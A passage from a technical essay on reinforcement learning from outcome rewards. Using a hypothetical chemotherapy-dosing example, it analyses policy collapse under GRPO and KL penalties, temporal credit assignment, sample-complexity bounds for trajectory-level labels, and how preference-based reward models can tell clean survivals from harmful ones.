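where μ is a policy's success rate and K its KL divergence from the reference. When β is small, a slight advantage in success outweighs a large loss of variety. In Dymetman's five-output example, one candidate policy is 93% valid and keeps the filtered model's proportions among its valid outputs. Another is 98% valid and puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With a weak enough penalty, the second candidate wins.

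Policies with high success rates tend to concentrate on few correct answers because repeating one correct answer is easy to learn. The policy only has to make the next token of that answer likely at each step. To match the reference proportions across all correct answers, it would have to coordinate its probabilities at every point where those answers branch.

Dymetman tests this on strings of three symbols, each of them 0, 1 or 2, where a string is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 strings are valid. The restricted policy chooses the third symbol based only on the second, so its choice cannot depend on the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. In both cases it gives almost no probability to the other six valid strings, whereas the filtered model would give them about 49%.

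The restriction explains only part of this. A fully valid policy in this class can produce at most three different strings, which accounts for the loss of six. Such a policy could produce all three repeated strings by copying its first symbol twice. It would be as valid as a policy that only produces 000, and with suitable proportions its KL divergence from the reference would be smaller, so its objective would be higher. The final collapse from three strings to one seems to result from gradient ascent, much like the drift in the survival table. Dymetman names imperfect optimisation as a separate difficulty and presents the link between weak penalties and collapse as a qualitative prediction, without a formal guarantee.

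In medicine, the simple policy might be to give a high dose every month, and the demanding one might be to adjust the dose to the patient's condition. If the network can reliably carry out only the simple policy, a weak penalty would let training settle on it even where the reference policy mostly produced clean survivals.

### Does collapse happen regardless of the penalty?

Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties or exploration bonuses, "as long as the objective remains expected return". But adding a KL penalty changes the objective, so this condition excludes the KL penalties that the claim is meant to cover. When successes earn the same reward, the penalised objective has a single best policy, which keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a related result, that if the reference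 policy gives every action nonzero probability, so does the penalised optimum. The optimum therefore cannot collapse completely, although it may give some actions far too little probability to matter.

Their experiments are more convincing than the theorem because they show the effect of penalties in actual training. One test uses a grid with two equally rewarded end points, where 35 paths lead to A and seven lead to B. The group trained a policy with GRPO and an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the optimal policy would make all 42 equally likely and send 83% of runs to A. The trained policy found both end points early on but ended up sending nearly all its runs to A, which had an early advantage because more paths led to it. A dosing policy would face the same imbalance if many dose schedules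 led to survival with harmful side effects and only a few led to survival without them.

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to divide each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group. On the grid, this kept A and B at similar frequencies. They also tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, using a 4-billion-parameter language model. Every method included a KL penalty towards the original model, and any valid answer earned 1. The scores are the share of all valid answers that the trained model produced when sampled repeatedly:

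| Puzzle type | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains show that how often an outcome occurs strongly affects what the model learns. They are weaker evidence that the KL penalty failed, because Sinha and colleagues give no score for the model before training. A model that rarely proposed most of the valid answers before training would also score low afterward, even if training perfectly preserved the ratios between answers. In a third test, on designing drug-like molecules, the rescaling raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task, but the rewards there were graded, so few molecules would have tied.

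Rescaling can separate clean survival from harmful survival only if someone has labelled them as different outcomes. If the recorded outcome is just "survived", all survivors share one frequency and one rescaled reward. With labels, a group of one clean survival, two harmful ones and a death gets rewards of 4, 2, 2 and 0. The GRPO advantages are then +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as when the designer scored harmful survival at 0.5. They match only because clean survival is rarer than harmful survival in this group. In a group with two clean survivals and one harmful one, the harmful survivor would get the largest advantage. Over time the method drives outcomes with the same original reward towards equal shares, so half the survivors would still be harmed.

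Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied collapse in longer training runs on mathematics, science and programming. They define a strategy as a group of responses that policy updates tend to reinforce or suppress together, and found that on mathematics problems these groups matched recognisable solution methods. They prove that GRPO and two of its variants will, with high probability, concentrate almost all of the model's probability on a problem on one strategy, provided accuracy stays above zero and below 100%. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy. They argue that training eventually pushes the model below that minimum, and that accuracy then falls abruptly.

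Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. During training, the model receives hints that suggest four different methods for each problem. A balancing term then penalises strategies that grow faster than others relative to the model before training. The results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on the MATH-500 problem set were:

| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
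|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 21.6% | 62.5% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% |
| GRPO with hints, no balancing | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference, and neither did the hints without the balancing term. On AIME 2026, the accuracy of every baseline eventually collapsed, with or without a penalty. The competition has only 30 problems, so with four attempts at each, the 13-point lead amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 120. The accuracies are also only indirect evidence of how the model divided its probability among strategies, but they fit the grid experiment, because a penalty that preserves the mix at its ideal optimum did little in practice.

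The balancing term is smallest when all strategies have grown by the same factor since training began. If it were applied to survivals, it would keep the ratio at 3, as the ideal KL optimum does.

On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, concentration did not necessarily lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues explain that their minimum applies only when different questions have different answers, and GPQA has only four possible answers. A survival reward is a more extreme case, because survival is the right answer for every patient. A policy could concentrate on survivals with harmful side effects while its survival rate stayed high, and designers who monitored only that rate would not notice the harm.

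### Harms that change the chance of survival

In the examples so far, each course of treatment had a guaranteed result, but real treatments change the odds. Suppose that 90% of patients survive a clean course and 80% survive a harmful one, because the toxicity kills some of them. The expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, so the reward favours the clean course by 0.1.

That difference depends only on the extra deaths, so it is the same whether the harmful course leaves its survivors with a rash or with failed kidneys. A usually mild side effect that occasionally kills would count for more than permanent nerve damage that never does. Likewise, a mistaken step in a language model's reasoning loses reward only to the extent that it leads to wrong final answers.

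Starting frequency can hide even this signal for a while. Suppose the policy again has three courses, with probabilities of 0.1 for the clean course, 0.3 for the harmful one and 0.6 for an ineffective one with no survivors. The average return is 0.33, and the advantages are 0.57 for the clean course and 0.47 for the harmful one. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives rates of 0.057 and 0.141, so the harmful course becomes more likely relative to the clean one, even though fewer patients survive it. When the equation is solved numerically, the ratio of harmful to clean rises from 3 to about 8 and begins to fall only once average survival is close to 80%, when the harmful course has almost no advantage left. Exact gradient ascent ends with the clean course, but anyone who stopped training when the survival rate levelled off would probably have a policy that harms most of its patients.

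With a KL penalty, the optimal ratio of harmful to clean courses depends on β. If the reference policy picks the harmful course three times as often and the clean course has a 0.1 advantage in survival, the ratio is 3e^(−0.1/β). At β = 0.2 it is 1.8, so the harmful course is still more common. The two are equally likely at β = 0.1/log 3, or about 0.09, and at β = 0.05 the ratio is 0.4. Designers of language models often use much weaker penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a common value. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

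Huang and colleagues prove a general version for KL and JS divergence, a related measure. If the best strategy's lead over the second best is large enough relative to the strength of the penalty, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the best one. The theorem needs a lead, so it doesn't apply to exact ties. But when courses differ even slightly in survival rate, a weak penalty doesn't prevent the optimum from concentrating on the course with the highest rate.

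If the figures were reversed, so that 90% survived the harmful course and 80% the clean one, the reward would push towards harm. The optimal ratio would rise to about 5 at β = 0.2 and 22 at β = 0.05. This could realistically happen in chemotherapy, where the more toxic course can raise or lower survival depending on the patient's condition and the dose. Some patients would accept serious damage for a ten-point better chance of survival. But the reward would also favour the harmful course if it saved only one extra patient in a thousand, and with a weak enough penalty, training would produce just as strong a preference for it.

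The date on which the designer counts survivors can change which course the reward favours. Suppose 92% of patients on the harmful course and 90% on the clean course leave hospital alive, but by day 90 delayed organ failure has cut survival on the harmful course to 80%, while survival on the clean course has fallen only to 88%. A reward for survival to discharge favours the harmful course by 0.02, whereas a reward for survival to day 90 favours the clean course by 0.08.

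## Delayed credit and missing information

A survival reward can fail to discourage a harmful dose for two reasons. The dose may lower the patient's chance of survival, but because the reward arrives months later and also depends on every other dose, it takes data from many patients to identify the harmful one. Or the harm may not affect survival at all, in which case the reward doesn't reflect it.

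Credit assignment covers delayed rewards, but not information missing from the reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines credit assignment as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome. It collects six descriptions of the problem from earlier papers, all versions of a question that Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. One is "given an outcome, how relevant were past decisions?" All six start from an outcome or reward that the learner already has, so none covers a harm missing from it.

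### Following the chance of survival

The usual tool for assigning credit is a *value function*, V(s), which estimates the average return from state s onwards under the current policy. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, V(s) estimates the patient's chance of survival. Training moves the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the state that followed it, and the estimate for the last state towards the actual outcome. Over many patients, the estimates for the early months come to reflect who lived and who died.

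The credit for a step is then the change in the estimate,

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with the actual outcome in place of V(s_{t+1}) at the last step. Here is how that works for one hypothetical survivor of a six-month course.

| Month | Event | Chance of survival afterwards | Credit for the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.90 | |
| 1 | Dose permanently damages nerves | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | Dose brings on a severe infection | 0.60 | −0.30 |
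| 3 | Infection starts to clear | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 4 | Infection clears | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| 5 | Tumour shrinks | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| 6 | Patient is alive at the end | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Without a value function, and with his starting 0.9 chance of survival as the baseline, all six doses would get +0.1. The value function instead gives the second dose −0.3 and the four later doses a total of +0.4. This is an improvement, because the policy learns to avoid the dose that nearly killed him even though he lived. But the first dose gets 0, even if the state records the nerve damage in full detail, because the damage doesn't change the forecast. A toxic dose that raised his chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.9 would get +0.3, however much it damaged his nerves.

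The six credits add up to +0.1, which is the outcome minus the starting estimate. The intermediate estimates always cancel in this sum, so two survivors with the same starting estimate receive the same total credit. The value function affects only how that total is divided among the individual credits.

A single change in the estimate also includes luck. Suppose the second dose lowers the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.6 in half of all patients in the same condition and raises it to 1 in the other half. The average afterwards is 0.8, so the dose gets an average credit of −0.1. This average credit is Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the average return after giving dose a in state s. Using the plain return gives the same expected gradient, because the return also averages Q(s,a) among patients in state s who received dose a, and subtracting the baseline V(s) leaves that gradient unchanged.

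An exact value function therefore makes the policy gradient less noisy without changing its average direction, and survivals that tied without it still tie. In practice, errors in the value estimates can bias the policy in either direction, but nothing in a survival reward would make those errors favour clean survivals.

### Recovering step rewards from a total

A learner could also try to work out each step's own reward when it knows only the sum. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse a simple way to do this with a fixed set of records. From a list of candidate step-reward functions, the learner picks the one whose sums come closest to the recorded totals:

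$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau,R)} \Bigl(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Bigr)^2$$

Here H is the number of steps and R is the total reward for one trajectory. If two recorded trajectories differ in a single step, the difference in their totals equals the difference in reward for that step. With enough overlapping trajectories, least squares can combine many such comparisons.

A fitted function can misrate individual doses and still get every total right, but only if the errors that cancel are the same for every patient who passes through a given state. For example, it could rate every dose in month one 0.1 too high and every dose in month two 0.1 too low without changing any policy's total. The proof assumes that what happens after a state depends only on that state, not on the path that led to it. Among patients who pass through the same state, errors before it are then independent of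 errors after it, so errors that vary between patients can't reliably cancel.

For this reason the theorem bounds the error in a policy's estimated return, and not in each step's reward. With n recorded trajectories and N candidate functions, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where J(π) is the true average return of policy π, J with the subscript r̂ is its average return under the fitted rewards, and ≲ hides a constant factor. Going from 6 steps to 24 multiplies the bound by 8. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, it takes 64 times as many patients to make up for that.

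C(π) measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and doses, of how often π reaches that state and gives that dose to how often the policy behind the records did. If π uses a dose that the records never contain, C(π) is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Earlier analyses used the ratio of probabilities for whole trajectories, which can be far larger. If the state is just the month, and π always gives a dose that the doctors gave half the time, the ratio is 2 at each step, but 64 for a six-dose course and 262,144 for 18 doses. Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for single steps is enough.

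All of this assumes that the recorded total is the sum of the true rewards for every step, including harms. If permanent nerve damage has a true reward of −0.5, the total for a survivor with that damage has to be 0.5. If his recorded total is 1, the same method fits step rewards that add up to the reward for survival alone. With more patients, the fit becomes more accurate and the estimated penalty for nerve damage approaches zero.

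Designers of language models often build step rewards from final outcomes by restarting the model from intermediate points and counting how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that the same policies remain best if each step's reward is its advantage under some fixed policy μ. The rewards that another policy π collects then add up, on average, to J(π) − J(μ), and J(μ) is a constant. Using Q directly as the reward can select a worse policy. Because advantage rewards only shift J by a constant, policies that tied under the original reward remain tied. Under a survival reward, J is the survival rate, so two policies that save equally many patients still receive the same total reward on average, although every dose now has its own reward.

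### What the delay costs

Jia and colleagues conclude that if training on total rewards does worse in practice than training on step rewards, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than the totals. Two later papers, each sharing authors with theirs, limit that claim.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data and gets feedback only at the end, as in some clinical trials. Its algorithm gets within ε of the best possible return after a number of episodes proportional to C_cov H³/ε², where the *coverability*, C_cov, measures how widely the available policies differ in the states and actions they reach. This guarantee requires the candidate functions to include the true reward and the best policy's values, and to satisfy a further technical condition. The algorithm fits the rewards and the value function together,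 because a learner that fits the rewards first and explores afterwards can get stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct its mistake.

They also construct a two-step problem in which the totals are nearly useless. The reward depends on d unknown numbers. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner gets a reward for each step, but the number needed grows exponentially in d if it gets only the total. The learner already knows how actions lead to states in this problem, so the only difficulty is separating the two rewards from their sum. This example is consistent with the positive result, which depends on coverability as well as on how complicated the reward is.

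In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study learning from fixed records in which each trajectory has one noisy label that equals the true return on average. Up to logarithmic factors, H⁴/ε² trajectories are enough with reasonable coverage, where H is the number of steps and ε is the allowed error, and no method can manage with fewer in the worst case. The known lower bound for records with a reward at every step is H³/ε². Their worst case is a chain with two actions and only one possible state at each step, which leaves the learner nothing to explore or predict, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number. For an 18-step sepsis record, that would mean up to roughly 18 times as many patients.

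The exponents in these papers are not directly comparable, because Ren and Xie let the return range from 0 to H while the other two cap it at 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, their H⁴ becomes H², which is better than the H³ that Jia and colleagues' bound implies.

These results all concern returns that are sums. Ren and Xie show that learning is much harder when a trajectory earns 1 only if every step succeeds. If each of H steps offers two actions and only one is right, only one of the 2^H possible sequences earns a reward, and nearly every label is 0. By their bound, a learner facing 18 steps needs at least 65,536 trajectories before its expected shortfall can drop below one eighth. Few treatments fail completely because of one wrong step, but a long mathematical proof may.

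### How far back an outcome reaches

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long sequences. The analysis compares two hypotheses, that step t was sound and that it contained a mistake. Let Δ² measure how differently these hypotheses distribute the patient's condition right after the step. Every later step blurs the difference, and η is the largest fraction of it that can survive one step. By the end, at most η^(H−t)Δ² remains, so telling the hypotheses apart with a total error rate of ε takes at least

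$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes. A patient who is either stable or deteriorating, and who switches between the two with probability p at each step, gives η = (1 − 2p)². A switching probability of about 2.6% corresponds to η = 0.9. With Δ² = 0.1, Emadi calculates that one million outcomes can reach back about 110 steps. At η = 0.7, or a switching probability of about 8%, they reach back only 32.

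The bound assumes that the two hypotheses differ at one step and that everything afterwards works the same way under both. It also requires some blurring at every step. Emadi argues that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not cover this setting because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The most restrictive assumption is that the test uses final outcomes alone. In Xu, Kamra and Liu's chemotherapy simulator, the program receives the tumour's size every month. It can learn directly how a dose changes the tumour's size the next month, and needs the final outcomes only to learn which tumours are fatal. The bound doesn't apply to a learner that uses the intermediate states in this way.

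The blurring that hides an early mistake also reduces the mistake's effect on survival. With a million outcomes, the smallest detectable difference between the two outcome distributions is about one in a million on Emadi's measure. If half the patients survive, that is a difference of at most 0.05 percentage points in the survival rate. Missing a mistake at one step therefore leads to few deaths, though mistakes at many steps could add up. But side effects don't become less harmful in the same way, because nerve damage from a dose in the first month is just as bad for the patient even if the dose's effect on survival has faded to nothing.

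Emadi proposes inspecting the process along the way, so that the signal has to travel only to the next inspection. When every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced inspections work best. In a simulation with 20 steps and three inspections, even spacing cut the worst-case error by 40–47% compared with other schedules. A monthly check on whether the patient is likely to live would shorten the delay in the same way, but it would address nerve damage only if it also covered nerves and the reward counted the result.

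### A harm that the label leaves out

No amount of data makes up for a harm that is missing from the label, and the proof is short. Take some feature of treatment that patients might value either way, such as heavy sedation for most of the course. Let S(τ) be 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, and let F(τ) be 1 if the course includes the sedation and 0 otherwise. Consider two possible true rewards:

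$$R_-(\tau) = S(\tau) - 0.5\,F(\tau), \qquad R_+(\tau) = S(\tau) + 0.5\,F(\tau)$$

R₋ penalizes sedation, and R₊ rewards it. The learner receives the full trajectories, including sedation, but its only label is S(τ), which is the same under both reward functions.

Suppose the patient will survive with or without sedation, so the only choice left is whether to sedate. Since the data have the same distribution in both cases, any training method produces the same policy in both, or the same mix of policies if the method involves chance. Letting the learner choose which treatments to try doesn't help, because each new label is also the same in both cases. Let q be the probability that the trained policy sedates the patient. A policy's *regret* is the best achievable average reward minus the policy's average reward.

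- If R₋ is true, the best policy never sedates and earns 1. The trained policy earns 1 − 0.5q, so its regret is 0.5q.
- If R₊ is true, the best policy always sedates and earns 1.5. The trained policy earns 1 + 0.5q, so its regret is 0.5(1 − q).

The two regrets add up to 0.5 for every q, so

$$\max\{0.5q,\; 0.5(1-q)\} \ge 0.25$$

Sedating half the patients at random achieves exactly 0.25, and no method can guarantee less, however many patients there are. If the feature is worth c instead of 0.5, the bound is c/2.

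This is a worst-case result, and a designer who knows something about the feature can do better on average. For example, a designer who is 95% sure that sedation is a burden can exclude sedation and expect a regret of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. But that confidence doesn't come from the survival labels, and it affects training only if the designer builds it into the reward or restricts the treatments.

The proof also requires that sedation might be beneficial. If it could only be harmful or neutral, a learner could always avoid it and have no regret in either case. Real treatment choices rarely work like that, since less sedation may mean more pain. Even when avoiding sedation is the safe choice, a policy gradient on survival does not favor it. Whether the policy learns to sedate depends on how often it chose sedation at the start and on the other influences that break ties between survivals.

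Ren and Xie allow labels to be wrong for individual patients as long as the errors average out. Leaving a harm out of the label causes a different kind of error. If sedation is a burden, a survival label is too high by 0.5 for every sedated survivor, so averaging over more patients does not reduce the error.

The label also doesn't have to be detailed. Suppose the true value of survival with harmful side effects is 0.5. A reviewer could label every death 0 and every survival without harmful side effects 1, then toss a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1 for each of the other survivors. These labels have the right averages, so they satisfy Ren and Xie's condition with one yes-or-no answer per patient, given months later. All three groups of theorists also prove versions of their bounds for labels that record only which of two trajectories is better, provided those judgements depend on the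 true returns.

If the label reflects the harm, the value function can identify the dose responsible. Suppose the patient with nerve damage scores 0.5 if he lives and 0 if he dies. If the policy seldom causes such damage, his expected score at the start is still about 0.9. After the first dose he has a 90% chance of scoring 0.5, so the estimate drops to 0.45 and the dose gets a credit of −0.45. It gets this credit even though his chance of survival hasn't changed and the label won't arrive for another five months. With the survival label, the same dose gets a credit of 0, and a more accurate value function only brings the estimated credit closer to 0.

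## How a reward learned from comparisons tells survivals apart

Scoring a harmful survival at 0.5 lets training trace the harm to a dose, but somebody has to choose the 0.5. Few doctors could say how many points to deduct for a damaged kidney, but most could compare two courses of treatment for the same patient and say which went better. A *preference reward* is a reward function fitted to such judgements. The *judge* that supplies them can be a person, a written rule or a language model.

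### From a ranking to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained neural networks this way on video games and simulated robots, with people as judges. Xu and colleagues apply the method to their simulated cancer patients, with a written rule as the judge. Their training loop has four steps:

1. Two separately trained policies treat the same patient, which gives two trajectories with the same starting point.
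2. The judge ranks the two trajectories.
3. Another neural network, the *reward model*, takes the state and dose at each step and outputs a reward. Training adjusts it so that the sum of its rewards over a trajectory predicts the judge's rankings.
4. Each policy takes a policy gradient step, with the reward model's output as its reward.

The loop then repeats, because the changed policies produce new trajectories to compare. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradients because they work well with a reward that changes during training.

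The third step needs a formula that connects returns to rankings. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works like chess ratings: the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Write R̂(τ) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over trajectory τ. The predicted probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is a logistic function of the difference in returns:

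$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\tau_1) - \hat R(\tau_2))}}$$

Let y be 1 if the judge picks τ₁ and 0 if the judge picks τ₂. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the judge's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bigl[\,y \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + (1-y)\log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\,\bigr]$$

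*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still treats this formula and loss as the standard framework. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses the same formula for a simulated robot arm, with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) as the judge. The paper also tries the Plackett–Luce model, which fits a ranking of several trajectories at once.

Gradient descent on the loss for one pair pushes every step reward in τ₁ by an amount proportional to y − P, and every step reward in τ₂ equally in the opposite direction. Suppose τ₁ is a clean survival and τ₂ a harmful one, the model gives them equal chances of being preferred (P = 0.5), and the judge picks the clean one (y = 1). Each step of the clean course then gets a push of +0.5, and each step of the harmful course gets −0.5. If a month has the same state and dose in both courses, the two pushes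 cancel. Over many pairs, reward falls for the steps that occur more often in the losing courses, such as a high dose when toxicity is already high.

If the judge prefers clean survival to harmful survival 9 times in 10, the training updates balance when the reward model predicts that preference with probability 0.9. The two returns must then differ by log 9, or 2.20. If the judge prefers harmful survival to death 99 times in 100, the difference is log 99, or 4.60. With the return for death set at 0, harmful survival has a return of 4.60 and clean survival 6.79.

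Comparisons determine only the differences between returns, so adding the same number to all three returns changes no prediction, and the policy gradient's baseline cancels it. Shifting the reward for each step, however, can change those differences when trajectories vary in length. Christiano and colleagues normalize step rewards to an average of zero, which is harmless when all the trajectories have the same length. Suppose instead that both survivors' courses last six months and the third patient dies after two. The average over those 14 months is 0.81 per step, so subtracting it takes 4.88 off each survival and only 1.63 off the death. Harmful survival is then only 1.34 above death, while clean survival is still 2.20 above harmful survival. The policy would therefore gain more by sparing a survivor the toxicity than by turning a death into a harmful survival.

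If the judge always prefers clean survival, no comparison favors the alternative, so the fitted difference between their scores grows without limit. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) treats the general case. The scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the competitors into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. Otherwise, a penalty term in the fit keeps them finite.

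Christiano and colleagues use such a penalty and also assume that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, so no predicted probability can exceed 95%. Winning 9 comparisons in 10 then corresponds to a difference in return of 2.83 instead of 2.20, and no finite difference can match 99 wins in 100. The gap between two returns therefore depends partly on the fitting method. It also depends on how reliably the judge prefers one trajectory, which is not the same as how much worse the other one is.

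Christiano and colleagues showed their judges clips of one or two seconds, not whole trajectories. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people comparing short segments consider not only what happened in each but also how far each decision fell short of the best one available. A doctor comparing only the first month of two courses of treatment would object to a reckless dose before any damage appeared. Fitting the usual formula to such judgements estimates how much worse each action is than the best action, not its reward. If the estimate is exact, using it as a reward leaves the same policies optimal.

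The two accounts of judgement agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Complete courses of treatment for the same patient meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the body's response is partly random. A doctor might overlook a bad result if the dose was sensible, but a written rule that ranks recorded results, like the one Xu and colleagues use, would still count that result against the course.

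### Two rules for the judge

One of Xu and colleagues' rules ranks survival above death and treats any two trajectories with the same outcome as tied. Another also ranks survival above death, but then ranks survivors by the sum of their final tumour size and toxicity.

The survival-only rule brings back the original problem. The simplest way to record a tie is y = 0.5, as Christiano and colleagues do when a person marks two clips as equally good. The push on the first trajectory is then 0.5 − P, which is zero only when the two returns are equal. If the reward model had learned a gap of 2.20 in favour of the clean survival, so that it predicted 0.9, a tied label would push the clean survival's return down by 0.4 and the harmful survival's up by 0.4. The loss on the pair is 1.20 at that gap and 0.69 at no gap, so training removes the gap and the learned reward becomes an outcome-only reward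 on a different scale.

Ties also become more common as treatment improves. If 40% of patients survive, 52% of pairs have the same outcome, and if 99% survive, 98% of pairs do. Christiano and colleagues say that ties still carry useful information as long as they are not too common.

Statisticians have models designed for ties, but these don't rescue the survival-only rule. As *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains, the Rao–Kupper model assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two scores is below a threshold. Davidson's model adds a tie as a third possible result. For a difference in scores d and a parameter ν that sets how common ties are, its probability is

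$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{\nu}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + e^{\nu}}$$

The probability of a tie is largest at d = 0, where the two scores are equal. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that both models make ties most likely when the scores are close. So if the judge calls every pair of survivors a tie, both models fit best when the survivors' scores are equal.

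A designer could instead drop the tied pairs, which *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists as a standard option. The remaining comparisons show only that both kinds of survival are preferred to death. Returns of 8 for clean survival, 5 for harmful survival and 0 for death fit them almost perfectly. If there are equally many comparisons of each kind, returns of 5, 8 and 0 fit just as well, but they would train the policy to prefer harm. Xu and colleagues found arbitrary gaps between tied trajectories when they dropped ties.

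The rule that ranks survivors by side effects trains the reward model to score them differently. If the rankings have the same frequencies as in the earlier example, the returns are 6.79, 4.60 and 0.

### The group of four again

Here is the original group of four under both rules, with advantages computed by the GRPO formula. The survival-only column is calculated as if each survival were preferred to death in 99 of 100 comparisons.

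| Trajectory | Return, survival only | Advantage | Return, side effects ranked | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean survival | 4.60 | +0.58 | 6.79 | +1.13 |
| Harmful survival | 4.60 | +0.58 | 4.60 | +0.24 |
| Harmful survival | 4.60 | +0.58 | 4.60 | +0.24 |
| Death | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.61 |

When the judge compares only survival, the advantages are the same as those from a reward of 1 or 0. When the judge also ranks side effects, the doses given to the survivor without harmful side effects get almost five times the weight of those given to the survivors with them. The doses of the survivors with harmful side effects still get a positive weight because their reward is above the group's average.

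The group of one clean and three harmful survivals now gives a signal, which it didn't before. The mean return is 5.14 and the standard deviation is 0.95, so the clean survival gets an advantage of +1.73 and each harmful survival gets −0.58. As in the discounting example, GRPO would give the same advantages if the gap between the clean and harmful returns were much smaller. It magnifies the reward model's errors in the same way. If the model scored four equally clean survivals at 6.80, 6.79, 6.79 and 6.78, their advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

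Dividing all three returns by 6.79 gives 1 for clean survival, 0.68 for harmful survival and 0 for death. A designer who scored harmful survival at 0.68 would get the same advantages. Here the 0.68 comes from the comparisons, and the update uses it in the usual way.

The starting frequencies still matter for a while. Suppose the policy that begins with 10% clean survival, 30% harmful survival and 60% death is trained by exact gradient ascent on the learned returns. In a numerical solution, the ratio of harmful to clean survivals first rises from 3 to about 3.5. It begins to fall once about 73% of patients survive, and the policy eventually settles on clean survival. Under the survival reward, the ratio kept rising.

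With a KL penalty, the optimal ratio of harmful to clean survivals is the reference ratio multiplied by e^(−2.20/β). At β = 1, this divides the reference ratio by 9, the judge's odds in favour of the clean course. A reference ratio of 3 becomes 1/3, so clean survivals are three times as common as harmful ones.

### What the comparisons need

In practice, the judge has to compare clean and harmful survivals directly. Comparisons with death could in principle reveal the gap, since clean survival beats death slightly more reliably than harmful survival does. But the returns above imply that death would beat clean survival once in 892 comparisons and harmful survival once in 100. After 100 comparisons of each kind, we would expect death to win about 0.1 times against clean survival and once against harmful survival, which is too few to tell the two apart. If the judge always ranks survival above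 death, these comparisons can't reveal the gap at all. In ten direct comparisons, clean survival would typically beat harmful survival nine times.

Jia and colleagues extend their bound on fitted step rewards to comparisons, and the new bound grows rapidly as rankings become nearly certain. The error in the fitted difference between two returns depends on length, coverage and the amount of data much as before, but with an additional factor of V e^(2V), where V is the range of possible returns. The term e^(2V) is about 794,000 at V = 6.79 and 81 at V = 2.20, the gap between the two survivals. They describe this exponential growth as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model. The bound is a worst case, and far too loose to estimate how many comparisons a real project needs.

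The comparisons also have to include pairs of one clean and one harmful survival. Two runs of the starting policy form such a pair only 6% of the time, compared with 48% for a survival and a death. If training on survival has already reduced clean survivals to 1.3% of runs, these pairs make up under 3%. A designer can choose which runs to compare, but can't form these pairs if the policy never produces a clean survival.

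The judge also needs evidence of the harm. A doctor who reads only discharge letters will rate two survivors as equal if the letters omit nerve damage, even if the doctor applies the rule carefully. In Xu and colleagues' simulator, the rule uses exact toxicity figures, so the judge is more reliable than one working from hospital records.

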